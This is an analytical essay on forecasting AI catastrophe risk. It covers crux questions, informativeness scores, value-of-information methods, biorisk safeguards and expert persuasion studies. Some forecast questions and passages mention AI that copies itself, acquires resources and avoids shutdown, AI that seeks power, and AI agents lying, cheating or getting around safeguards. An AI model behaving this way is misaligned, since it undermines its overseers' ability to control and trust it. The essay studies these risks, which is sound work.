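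| Will there be a theoretical solution to alignment that experts chosen by the worried group accept? | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Will METR or a similar body find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will top superforecasters be over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 0.00% | 0.45% |
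| Will US economic growth average at least 4% a year from 2023? | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Both sides' top question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mere deference, because a superforecaster who learns in 2030 that other superforecasters have become worried can infer that they have seen something worrying. The sceptics didn't trust alignment researchers in the same way. One sceptic said that these researchers' current reasoning was unpersuasive, so a later change in their views wouldn't necessarily be persuasive either.

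Such questions score well partly because their answers would reflect everything that one's peers might learn by 2030. This makes them poor guides to research. The only way to investigate in advance whether superforecasters will be worried in 2030 is to look for the evidence that might worry them, and the question doesn't identify that evidence.

Apart from these, the worried group mostly wanted to know about alignment, and the sceptics about lethal technology and AI systems that seek power. Many sceptics argued that extinction was unlikely because killing everyone is hard, so they would learn a lot from advances in lethal technology, whereas the worried participants already expected such technology to exist.

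Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that, apart from the questions about peers, the two sides' top cruxes had nothing in common. This conclusion depends on their choice to rank questions by median raw score, which puts the METR question eighth for the sceptics. By the percent-of-maximum score, it comes second for the sceptics and is also in the worried group's top five, which makes it the closest thing to a shared crux in the project.

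Six questions had a median score of zero on both sides. Some covered popular topics, such as whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them, whether AI would become a partisan issue, and near-term economic growth. Several participants saw little connection between growth and catastrophe. Others found 4% growth unremarkable because the US economy had grown at about that rate in the late 1990s.

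Economic growth is still relevant to the debate. Participants also forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2070. The question had a median score of 8.93% in the worried group, higher than any question with a 2030 deadline, but only 0.02% among the sceptics. The median forecast was 43% in the worried group and 2% among the sceptics. Across both groups, ten people said such growth would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an AI able to transform the economy would also be dangerous, and others that such growth would mean people had found a way to control it.

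A question can also score zero because it is poorly worded. Both sides considered instrumental convergence important to the risk. But a question about whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate it by 2030 scored zero, because some participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce and would show little.

### Interview questions against popular ones

The conditional-trees study tested whether deliberately searching for cruxes works better than using questions that already interest people. McCaslin and colleagues took 13 questions from their interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Seven or eight superforecasters scored each question. A separate group of 11 worried experts scored some of the same questions, with four to six answering each.

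| Question | Source | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | Interview | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel or other basics | Interview | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Interview | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
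| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | Interview | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Extinction-level pathogens are feasible and fairly cheap | Interview | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Nobody has built an aligned AGI | Interview | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platform | 2027 | 0.28% | Not asked |
| An AI beats at least two of three graduate students in a two-hour test | Platform | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

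These are averages of the percent-of-maximum scores. For the superforecasters, nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions with a deadline of 2030 or earlier, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the two sets were equally informative). For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

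This is partly because platform users weren't looking for cruxes. Two of the popular questions, about AI-made films and chess, scored 0.00%. Nearly half of the topic labels the researchers gave to platform questions concerned AI capabilities or investment, and only 7% concerned harm from AI, compared with 20% for the interview questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments that want early warning of an existential threat could be paying too much attention to capabilities and investment. Their results only partly support this, because revenue from deep learning came second among the superforecasters' 2030 questions.

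The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity but filtered most of the interview questions using quick scores, some of them from the same superforecasters. The filtering probably gave the interview questions little advantage among the 2030 questions, where the quick scores hardly predicted the later scores. It may have inflated the elevenfold figure, because the quick scores predicted the results for later deadlines much better.

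The ninefold figure also comes only from superforecasters who are sceptical of AI risk. The experts scored just two platform questions, and the one about the contest with graduate students ranked third of the 13 questions they were asked about. They might have found other popular questions informative too.

The experts also found later questions far more useful. Questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, against 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. The superforecasters showed no clear difference. If the experts' scores are roughly right, most of what could change worried people's minds won't be known by 2030.

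### How much one person can change

The question about AI locking people out of basic services ranked first among the 2030 questions with both groups, but this apparent agreement depends heavily on one of the eight superforecasters. That person gave it a score of 25%, which accounts for 3.1 points of the group's 3.55% average. The other seven averaged only about 0.5%. The general result doesn't depend on this question, since without it the interview questions for 2030 would still have been about six times as informative as the platform ones.

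This superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the lockout at 0.5%, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if the lockout happened. Such an unlikely event could score so highly because futures where it occurred made up half of the forecaster's total extinction risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%).

McCaslin and colleagues kept this answer in the average because an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid missing an important idea, but the question about pathogens is a better choice for someone who wants one that most superforecasters would find useful. Its highest score from any individual was only 5.2%, yet it ranked first after scores were adjusted for each person's typical level and spread. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant in either group. In the 2023 project,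 the worried group's top questions stayed near the top once Rosenberg and colleagues allowed for chance, but many of the other questions were too close to rank reliably.

In both studies, sceptics cared more about concrete harm and lethal technology, and worried people cared more about alignment. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the eight superforecasters in the conditional-trees study had also taken part in the 2023 project.

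### Small probabilities and unstable answers

For people with very low estimates of the risk, a small change in one answer can greatly change a question's score. A sceptic might put the risk at 0.1% and give a crux a 1% chance of resolving "yes". If a "yes" would raise the sceptic's estimate to 1%, the question scores about 1.8% of the maximum. If it would raise the estimate to 5%, the question scores about 21%. Few people can tell whether a hypothetical event in 2030 should leave them at 1% or at 5%, but that choice determines whether the question is ordinary or would top every list.

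By answering 10%, the sceptic would be saying that all of the risk depends on the crux, and any higher answer would be incoherent. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 incoherent answers, about 2% of the total. Dropping them removes impossible combinations of numbers, but not coherent ones that people chose carelessly.

Answers from the same people also changed over time. The superforecaster who scored the lockout question at 25% had scored it at 1.8% two months earlier, with the same wording. The same person's score for the pathogen question fell from 43% in that earlier round to 1.2% after the researchers finished its wording. In the 2023 project, participants forecast the METR question twice, with very slightly different wordings. The sceptics' median score was 0.05% when they spent ten minutes on it and 0.90% when they spent an hour.

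More thought can reverse the direction in which an answer moves beliefs. Another question was whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe after a "yes" was 37%, which made the event one of their most alarming. In the hour-long version it was 17%, below their starting estimate. One worried participant said 90% and another said 6%. They may have been imagining different responses to the deaths.

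Even with stable answers, the score would measure how much an answer changes people's estimates of the risk, not how much the event itself changes the risk. A person might think that safety regulation reduces risk and still become more worried on hearing that it had passed, because governments might act only after something alarming had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants took into account everything that a "yes" would imply about the world. A high score therefore doesn't mean that bringing about the reassuring answer would reduce the risk.

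### Related questions and rare events

Scores for different questions can't be added together. If two questions always had the same answer, each might score 5%, but learning both would still be worth only 5%. Many of the cruxes overlap. For example, if METR finds that AI can survive on its own, it is also more likely that AI writes and deploys new AI. Questions can also be worth more together than apart. Learning that AI has become very powerful may barely change someone's estimate of the risk until they also learn whether anyone can control it.

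The 2023 participants didn't give forecasts for combinations of answers, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap between the two sides would remain if all the questions resolved at once. The superforecasters in the conditional-trees study did forecast every combination of answers to four of its questions, about the lockout, pathogens, a million deaths and an AI that seeks power. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its present level if all four answers were "yes", and fall to about 0.3 times that level if all four were "no". The four answers together could therefore move these forecasters much further than any one of them, though two of the questions won't resolve until 2050.

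A ranking by expected movement can also place events low even if they would change beliefs a lot by happening. The sceptics gave the two deadly AI events a 0.25% chance in the hour-long version, so the question had a median score of 0.01%. Yet a "yes" would have raised their median estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%, more than any other question in the project. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and list them separately, without weighting them by probability. They do the same for "green flags", the events that would be most reassuring. For the worried group, the most reassuring event was a theoretical solution to alignment, which they gave a 5% chance and which would cut their median estimate from 25% to 2%.

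## Which answers would change a safety decision

The answer to a question can change someone's estimate of the risk a lot without changing what they would do. People who want AI development to slow down because they see a 25% risk of catastrophe would probably still want it to at 20% or 30%. Decision theorists therefore value an answer by how much it improves people's choices.

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). They compare what someone can expect from choosing the best act now with what they can expect from learning the answer first and then choosing. The difference is the *decision value*:

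Decision value = average payoff of the best act chosen after learning the answer − payoff of the best act chosen now

The average weights each answer by how likely the person thinks it is. The decision value of a free, immediate answer can't be negative, because the person can always ignore it. It is zero if the same act is best whatever the answer is.

### A decision about delay

Suppose a government could halve the chance of a catastrophe by delaying the development of more powerful AI. The delay would cause a loss of 1 unit, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100. If the chance of a catastrophe without the delay is p, the delay prevents a loss of 50p units on average. It is worthwhile when 50p is more than 1, so when p is above 2%.

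Rosenberg and colleagues illustrated their informativeness scores with the cruxes of a sceptic and a worried participant. The sceptic puts the risk at 1% and so would not delay, because a delay would lose 1 to gain 0.5. The sceptic's crux has a 20% chance of resolving "yes", which would raise the estimate to 3.37%. A delay would then gain 1.685 and lose 1, for a net gain of 0.685. A "no" would lower the estimate to 0.41%, and the sceptic still wouldn't delay. The decision value is therefore 0.2 × 0.685, or 0.137.

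The worried participant starts with an estimate of 25% and would delay. A "yes" to their crux would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Both are well above 2%, so the participant would delay either way. The crux therefore has a decision value of zero, even though its raw informativeness score is more than five times that of the sceptic's crux.

These results depend on the assumed cost of delay. An answer is worth something only if the break-even point lies between the estimates a person would hold after a "yes" and after a "no". This requires the delay to cost between about 0.2 and 1.7 units for the sceptic and between 3.1 and 14.9 for the worried participant, so no single cost would make both cruxes worth answering.

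If the break-even point for a delay is 2%, answering the METR question, the project's strongest convergent crux, wouldn't change Yael's or Blake's decision. Yael's estimate would end up at 19.4% or 30.5%, which favors a delay, and Blake's at 0.196% or 0.22%, which doesn't. Even a theoretical solution to alignment, the most reassuring event for the worried group, would only lower that group's median estimate to 2%, the break-even point.

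### When 1% and 25% call for the same response

One of the project's sceptics thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". This person's break-even point must be below 1%, either because they think precautions are less burdensome than in the example or because they think a catastrophe would be worse. An answer that moved their estimate within the range from 1% to 25% would not change the response they favour, although that range covers most of the gap between the two groups.

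But this holds only if there is nothing further that a 25% risk would justify and a 1% risk would not. Suppose the government could also choose a long delay, which costs 10 and removes nine-tenths of the risk. The expected losses, including the cost of the delay, are then:

| Estimate of the risk | No delay | Short delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **1.0** | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 6.2% | 6.2 | **4.1** | 10.6 |
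| 25% | 25.0 | 13.5 | **12.5** |
| 29.7% | 29.7 | 15.9 | **13.0** |

The worried participant would now choose the long delay, but would switch to the short one after good news. Switching would save about 6.5 units, and the chance of good news is 20%, so a crux that was worth nothing is now worth about 1.3 units. Someone who wants to know whether a question matters for policy therefore has to list the available policies first, including the drastic ones.

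### Perfect, partial and sample information

The delay example assumes that people learn the true answer to the crux. A real study may get it wrong. Health economists, who use these calculations to decide which medical research to fund, distinguish four measures, which *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, a guide to good practice in the field, explains how to compute. With the sceptic's numbers, they come out as follows:

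| Measure | What the decision-maker learns | Value to the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of perfect information | Everything uncertain that bears on the decision | 0.495 |
| Expected value of partial perfect information | The true answer to one question | 0.137 |
| Expected value of sample information | The result of a particular study | 0.060, if the study is right 90% of the time |
| Expected net benefit of sampling | The same, minus the cost of the study | 0.040, if the study costs 0.02 |

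With perfect information, the sceptic would delay only in futures where that would prevent a catastrophe. These are 0.5% of all futures, and delaying would gain 99 in each, so the expected gain is 0.495. Resolving the crux would provide a little over a quarter of that.

The study's value falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. If it is right 90% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, a "yes" result would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 2.5%, enough to justify a delay. If it is right only 80% of the time, half of its "yes" results would be false alarms. A "yes" would then raise the estimate to only 1.9%, so the sceptic wouldn't delay and the study would be worth nothing. A laboratory choosing between a cheap, rough test and an expensive, careful one could use this kind of calculation to work out how accurate the test needs to be.

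*Value of information analysis for research decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) explains why health services use this method. When a budget is fixed, money spent on the wrong treatment can't be spent on other patients, whose health suffers, so there may be value in research that prevents the mistake. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to calculate that value. An analyst converts the health gains from each policy into money. In Britain, the body that assesses new treatments values a year of healthy life at about £20,000 to £30,000. The analyst then subtracts the cost of each policy and finds the one with the highest expected net benefit. Finally, the analyst multiplies the value of the information per person by the number of people the decision will affect, and compares the total with the cost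 of the study.

*The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)*, a British analysis of a scheme for reassessing penicillin allergies, estimates that the best follow-up trial would have 840 participants, cost £1.85 million and have a net value of £241.7 million. Recruiting 1,267 participants instead would hardly change the net value, but what the trial measured mattered a great deal. The larger trial would be worth £17.2 million if it collected only clinical outcomes, and £241.5 million if it also collected costs and patients' quality of life. A more precise estimate of the clinical effect alone would therefore have left out most of what the decision depended on.

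Jackson and colleagues also describe using these methods when nobody has specified a decision and the aim is just to estimate a quantity well. The value of an answer is then how much it reduces the uncertainty, which they measure by the variance of the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's informativeness score is the same kind of measure, with entropy in place of variance. This is why the institute can call the score "value of information" even though it involves no choices or costs.

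### Forecasts with safeguards attached

Conditional forecasts are more useful for decisions when some of the conditions are actions a government or company could take. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about whether large language models might help people cause an epidemic. The participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under various assumptions about AI and about precautions.

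| Assumption | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models' weights private and stop users from tricking the models into giving dangerous help. The law would also require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

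These figures bear much more directly on a decision than an estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 does. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the safeguards would save about 850 lives a year on average if AI enabled half of non-experts to make the virus. Without that AI capability, they could save at most 300 a year, by eliminating the entire 0.3% baseline risk. If the safeguards cost as much as a government would pay to save 500 lives a year, it should adopt them only if AI has the capability. If they cost far less, they may be worth adopting before anyone knows whether it does.

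This arithmetic is rough, partly because it subtracts one median from another and the two may come from different experts. Some forecasters may also have assumed that governments adopted the safeguards because something had frightened them, but a government deciding whether to require DNA screening only needs to know what the screening would do.

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's model o3 and found by April 2025 that it already matched them. The institute thinks that models had probably met another of the conditions too, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats. The experts had said that AI matching top virologists would raise the risk fivefold, so an official who relied on their 0.3% estimate would have been using a figure that their own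 reasoning no longer supported. Getting this answer took only a test of an existing model.

But the test covered knowledge of laboratory problems, not the ability to solve them by hand. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a randomised trial in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks. They asked forecasters to estimate the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 given different results from a similar trial with newer models. The median estimate was 0.3% if only 5% of novices succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half succeeded.

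A regulator could use such a curve to set a trigger. If a safeguard would be worth its cost at an annual risk of 0.7%, the regulator could commit in advance to requiring it once a quarter of novices succeed with AI help. Forecasters, researchers and companies could then all watch for that success rate, knowing that reaching it would make the safeguard mandatory.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

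Several AI companies already use rules of this kind. Their published safety frameworks include *capability thresholds*, which require the company to take certain precautions if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Whether a model will reach a threshold is a forecasting question, and the answer determines what the company must do. Thresholds can be useful even to people whose estimates of extinction risk differ a hundredfold, because they only have to agree on what the company should do next, not on what the answer would imply for the year 2100.

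In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security against theft and extra filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it added the protections because it could no longer rule this out, as it had with earlier models.

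It makes sense to take precautions before knowing whether a model is dangerous if they cost much less than the harm they would prevent. If protections cost a thousandth of the loss they would prevent, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.1%. A company that waited until it was sure would be acting as if the protections cost almost as much as the loss.

It is less clear that companies would behave this way when the action is expensive. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that a company's promise to pause if certain conditions hold is always easier to get than an outright pause. He argues that to keep such a promise, companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence that involves guessing how others will behave, which they tend not to do. The Opus 4 case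 is only a partial counterexample. The evidence was ambiguous, but it concerned Anthropic's own model, and the precautions still let the company sell it.

There is also no agreed way to decide where a threshold should be. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two leading proposals. One estimates the risk from particular scenarios, and the other sets thresholds using a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others. The paper lists open questions about almost every part of the process, including what evidence to use and how to check whether a risk model is any good. A threshold can therefore specify precisely what an AI model must do to trigger the precautions, even though the choice of where to set it is still largely a matter of judgement.

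### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Every calculation so far has needed someone to supply a probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't use estimates of existential risk from AI. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify such an estimate.

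Forecasters can't use past cases to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, the way car insurers do for accidents, because nothing like it has happened before. They also lack a well-tested theory. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments behave, which nobody can model in this way. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting numbers as feelings in numerical form, and note that they vary by orders of magnitude.

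Their most interesting argument is that a good track record can't solve this, because it shows almost nothing about whether someone overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and those differences barely affect their scores. Reliably identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which is based on squared errors.

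Underestimates are easier to detect than overestimates. A forecaster who gives a rare event a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score if the event happens, so forecasters who are unsure of a small risk have a reason to report the high end of their range.

This is a serious problem for the delay example, because the sceptic's 0.137 depends on telling a 0.41% risk from a 3.37% risk, and no feasible track record could show that somebody is good at this. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as the best exercise of its kind, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. These medians fall on either side of the 2% break-even point, so the policy would depend on which panel was used.

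They also warn against a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should settle how a person lives. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, then almost any probability of it justifies almost any precaution. In the delay example, counting a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000,000 instead of 100 lowers the break-even point from 2% to 0.0002%. Hardly any answer to a crux could bring a worried person's estimate below that. Further evidence about the size of the risk would then have almost no effect on the decision, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the reasoning.

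Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. DNA screening may be an example, since it would also hinder attackers who don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a role for forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects, where forecasters can build a relevant track record. A company could use such forecasts to judge when a capability threshold is likely to matter.

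However, they think restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The same reader added that governments should also want policies that do some good if the risk is high. A second reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they can't learn from a single overall probability. In the delay example, the assumed change is a halving of the risk, which is at least as hard to justify as the 1% or the 25%.

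The reader who said that uncertainty works in both directions has a point. A government that refuses to use probabilities still has to choose, and if it doesn't delay, it is acting as though the risk is below the break-even point. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers first, because a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. People may disagree about whether that principle should apply when the possible harm includes everyone's death, but forecasts won't settle that disagreement because it is about values.

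A decision-maker often doesn't need an exact probability. It may be enough to work out the break-even point, the level of risk above which a precaution is worth taking, and judge whether the risk is clearly above or below it. Most of the forecasters in these studies would support a precaution that is justified at any risk above one in a million, and very few would support one that is justified only above 60%. The unreliability of the estimates matters most for policies with break-even points between roughly 0.1% and 25%, where the two sides of the debate disagree.

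Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who is much more worried about AI, responded two years later in *Science and speculation* (2026). She has more sympathy for the argument than most people who share her concerns. She compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence because strict rules guard against bias. She expects that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI rules.

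She objects that the strict rules are slow. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. We may not have that much time with AI. METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When it tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants feared having to do their normal work without AI, so they dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on.

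Cotra still thinks scientists might agree on enough to justify serious technical standards before it is too late. They now have AI systems to study, and there are thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating or getting around safeguards. Cotra agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that policy should normally rest on evidence that doesn't depend on people's starting assumptions. She disagrees with them about the size of the risk, and their dispute also depends heavily on whether such evidence will arrive in time.

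### Answers that come too late

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, is less hopeful about the timing. He expects several basic disputes about AI to remain open until it is too late to change course. His estimate of the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone, about 50%, reflects those disputes, and he doesn't claim it is precise. He expects what people do over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome. He therefore wants a pause in AI development now, and warns against letting the disputes crowd out urgent discussions.

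An answer that arrives too late can lose its decision value even though its informativeness score stays the same. Suppose a delay that starts today would halve the risk, but one that starts after the crux resolves would remove only a quarter of it. After a "yes", the sceptic's risk estimate would still move to 3.37%, but a delay would then have a benefit of only 0.84 and a downside of 1. The sceptic wouldn't delay, so the answer's value would fall from 0.137 to zero. The worried participant could gain 11.5 by delaying today, but only 5.25 by waiting for the answer first.

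Researchers who study chemical safety have included the harm from delay in their calculations. American regulators list more than 86,000 chemicals, and only a small fraction have had detailed toxicity tests. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, add up the time needed to run a test, reach a decision and put it into effect. People remain exposed to the chemical during that time, so they count the resulting harm against the test, along with its price. They call the result the *expected value of delayed sample information*. In their illustrations, speed had a large effect on a test's value, even when the faster test reduced uncertainty by less.

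The same trade-off occurs in medicine. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* describes a hypothetical new treatment where two more years of research would better inform the decision for 5,000 later patients. The research would gain 435.5 years of good health, but waiting for the results would lose 127.4, so it is worthwhile, with a net gain of 308.1 years. It would not be worthwhile if waiting did four times as much harm.

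*Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* distinguishes between a health service approving a treatment while researchers collect more data and withholding it until the data arrive. Withholding makes more sense when approval would be hard to reverse or would incur large unrecoverable costs. By that standard, a company should be especially reluctant to publish a powerful model's weights while still studying the dangers, because it can't take the weights back.

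A pause can also keep options open until an answer arrives. Suppose the sceptic's crux would resolve a tenth of the way through the delay. The government would then continue after a "yes", for an overall gain of 0.685, or stop after a "no", for a loss of 0.1. The average result is 0.2 × 0.685 − 0.8 × 0.1, a gain of 0.057. So even a sceptic who would reject the full delay should accept a provisional one if the answer would otherwise come too late to use.

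This depends on the government being able to end the pause as easily as it began it, and on the crux being resolved quickly. It also assumes that a pause reduces the risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, there is no reason to start a pause.

Irving's point about timing also doesn't justify a pause by itself. If no useful answer can arrive in time, people have to act on the estimates they have now. At Irving's 50%, the delay in the example would save 25 units and lose 1, while at the sceptics' median of 0.12% it would save only 0.06. The two sides would still disagree when they had to decide, so it may be more useful to look for precautions that both would accept.

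Irving and Cotra may be talking about different answers. The disputes Irving describes as fundamental could remain open for many years. But to apply a standard that requires safeguards once AI can help novices make a virus, researchers need only a laboratory trial, which they can finish in months.

### Ranking questions by decision value

Neither Rosenberg et al. nor McCaslin et al. rank their questions by decision value, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a full ranking of that kind for AI risk.

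Such rankings are uncommon even in medicine, where the methods are well established. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks* reviewed 78 studies that set priorities for clinical trials. Of these, 57 relied on people's judgement, through Delphi surveys, workshops and similar methods. Six used quantitative approaches such as value of information, and 14 combined the two.

An analyst could make a rough start with the forecasts from the 2023 project. Turning them into decision values would require a set of possible policies, with the cost of each and an estimate of how much it would reduce the risk. Nobody knows these figures well, but the analyst could repeat the calculation with break-even points from, say, 0.1% to 30% and see which questions stay near the top.

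Each decision would need its own list of the answers that could change it. A trial of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory could greatly help a company choose its safeguards, but it wouldn't affect the decision of a government that would pause AI development whatever the trial found.

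## Do experts change their minds after arguing over cruxes?

The evidence needed to answer a crux can take years to arrive, but if experts disagree because some of them have missed a good argument, a well-run debate should bring their estimates closer together sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice, first in a large tournament and then in a small project with people from the two extremes of opinion, and neither side persuaded the other in either case.

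### The 2022 persuasion tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The incentives favoured both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts, so participants had a reason to share their best arguments.

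The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a less extreme AI catastrophe, they gave 12% and 2.13%. Experts were more pessimistic about the other extinction risks too, but the difference was much larger for AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially on questions about the distant future, where a wrong answer won't embarrass anyone soon.

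Karger and colleagues offer two findings in support. The strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. The second finding is stronger evidence, because misjudging what other participants think is a mistake, while someone could have good reasons to expect little harm this decade and great harm this century. But both findings concern only one side, and the superforecasters didn't change their minds either.

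Some critics blamed the tournament itself, and Rosenberg and colleagues quote three of them. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that even a smart person could absorb the case for AI risk in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although the institute says its experts included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories. Damien Laird thought discussion within teams declined as the tournament went on.

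### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute designed its second project partly to test these complaints. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

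The two groups debated and looked for cruxes together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The researchers also asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history. Most of the sceptics attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

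Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at the start and again at the end:

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Worried group, start | Worried group, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

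The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried. Five of them raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one only corrected a typing error. Nearly all of the convergence came from the worried group, in which six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. If each of those six had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all six going down would have been less than 2%, so something probably pushed them in the same direction.

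The debate may not have caused these changes. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were beginning to react. Three of the six credited policy responses. One of them, who went from 60% to 30%, cited a change in public attitudes that had led to a joint statement by leading figures. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking more deeply about the regulations society might adopt, and the project's discussions could have prompted that thinking. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", and one gave no reason.

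The project had no comparison group that made forecasts in the same two months without debating. Such a group would have helped to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the arguments.

These changes also cast some doubt on the cruxes. The worried participants often predicted that a particular policy would barely affect their estimates, yet within weeks three of them changed their estimates in response to policy news. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may not update as they say they will.

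### Too little engagement, or the wrong people

Rosenberg and colleagues consider several explanations for the stalemate, the first being that participants hadn't engaged enough. They call their evidence against this "moderate" in the report's summary, which fits better than "strong", the word they use in its conclusion.

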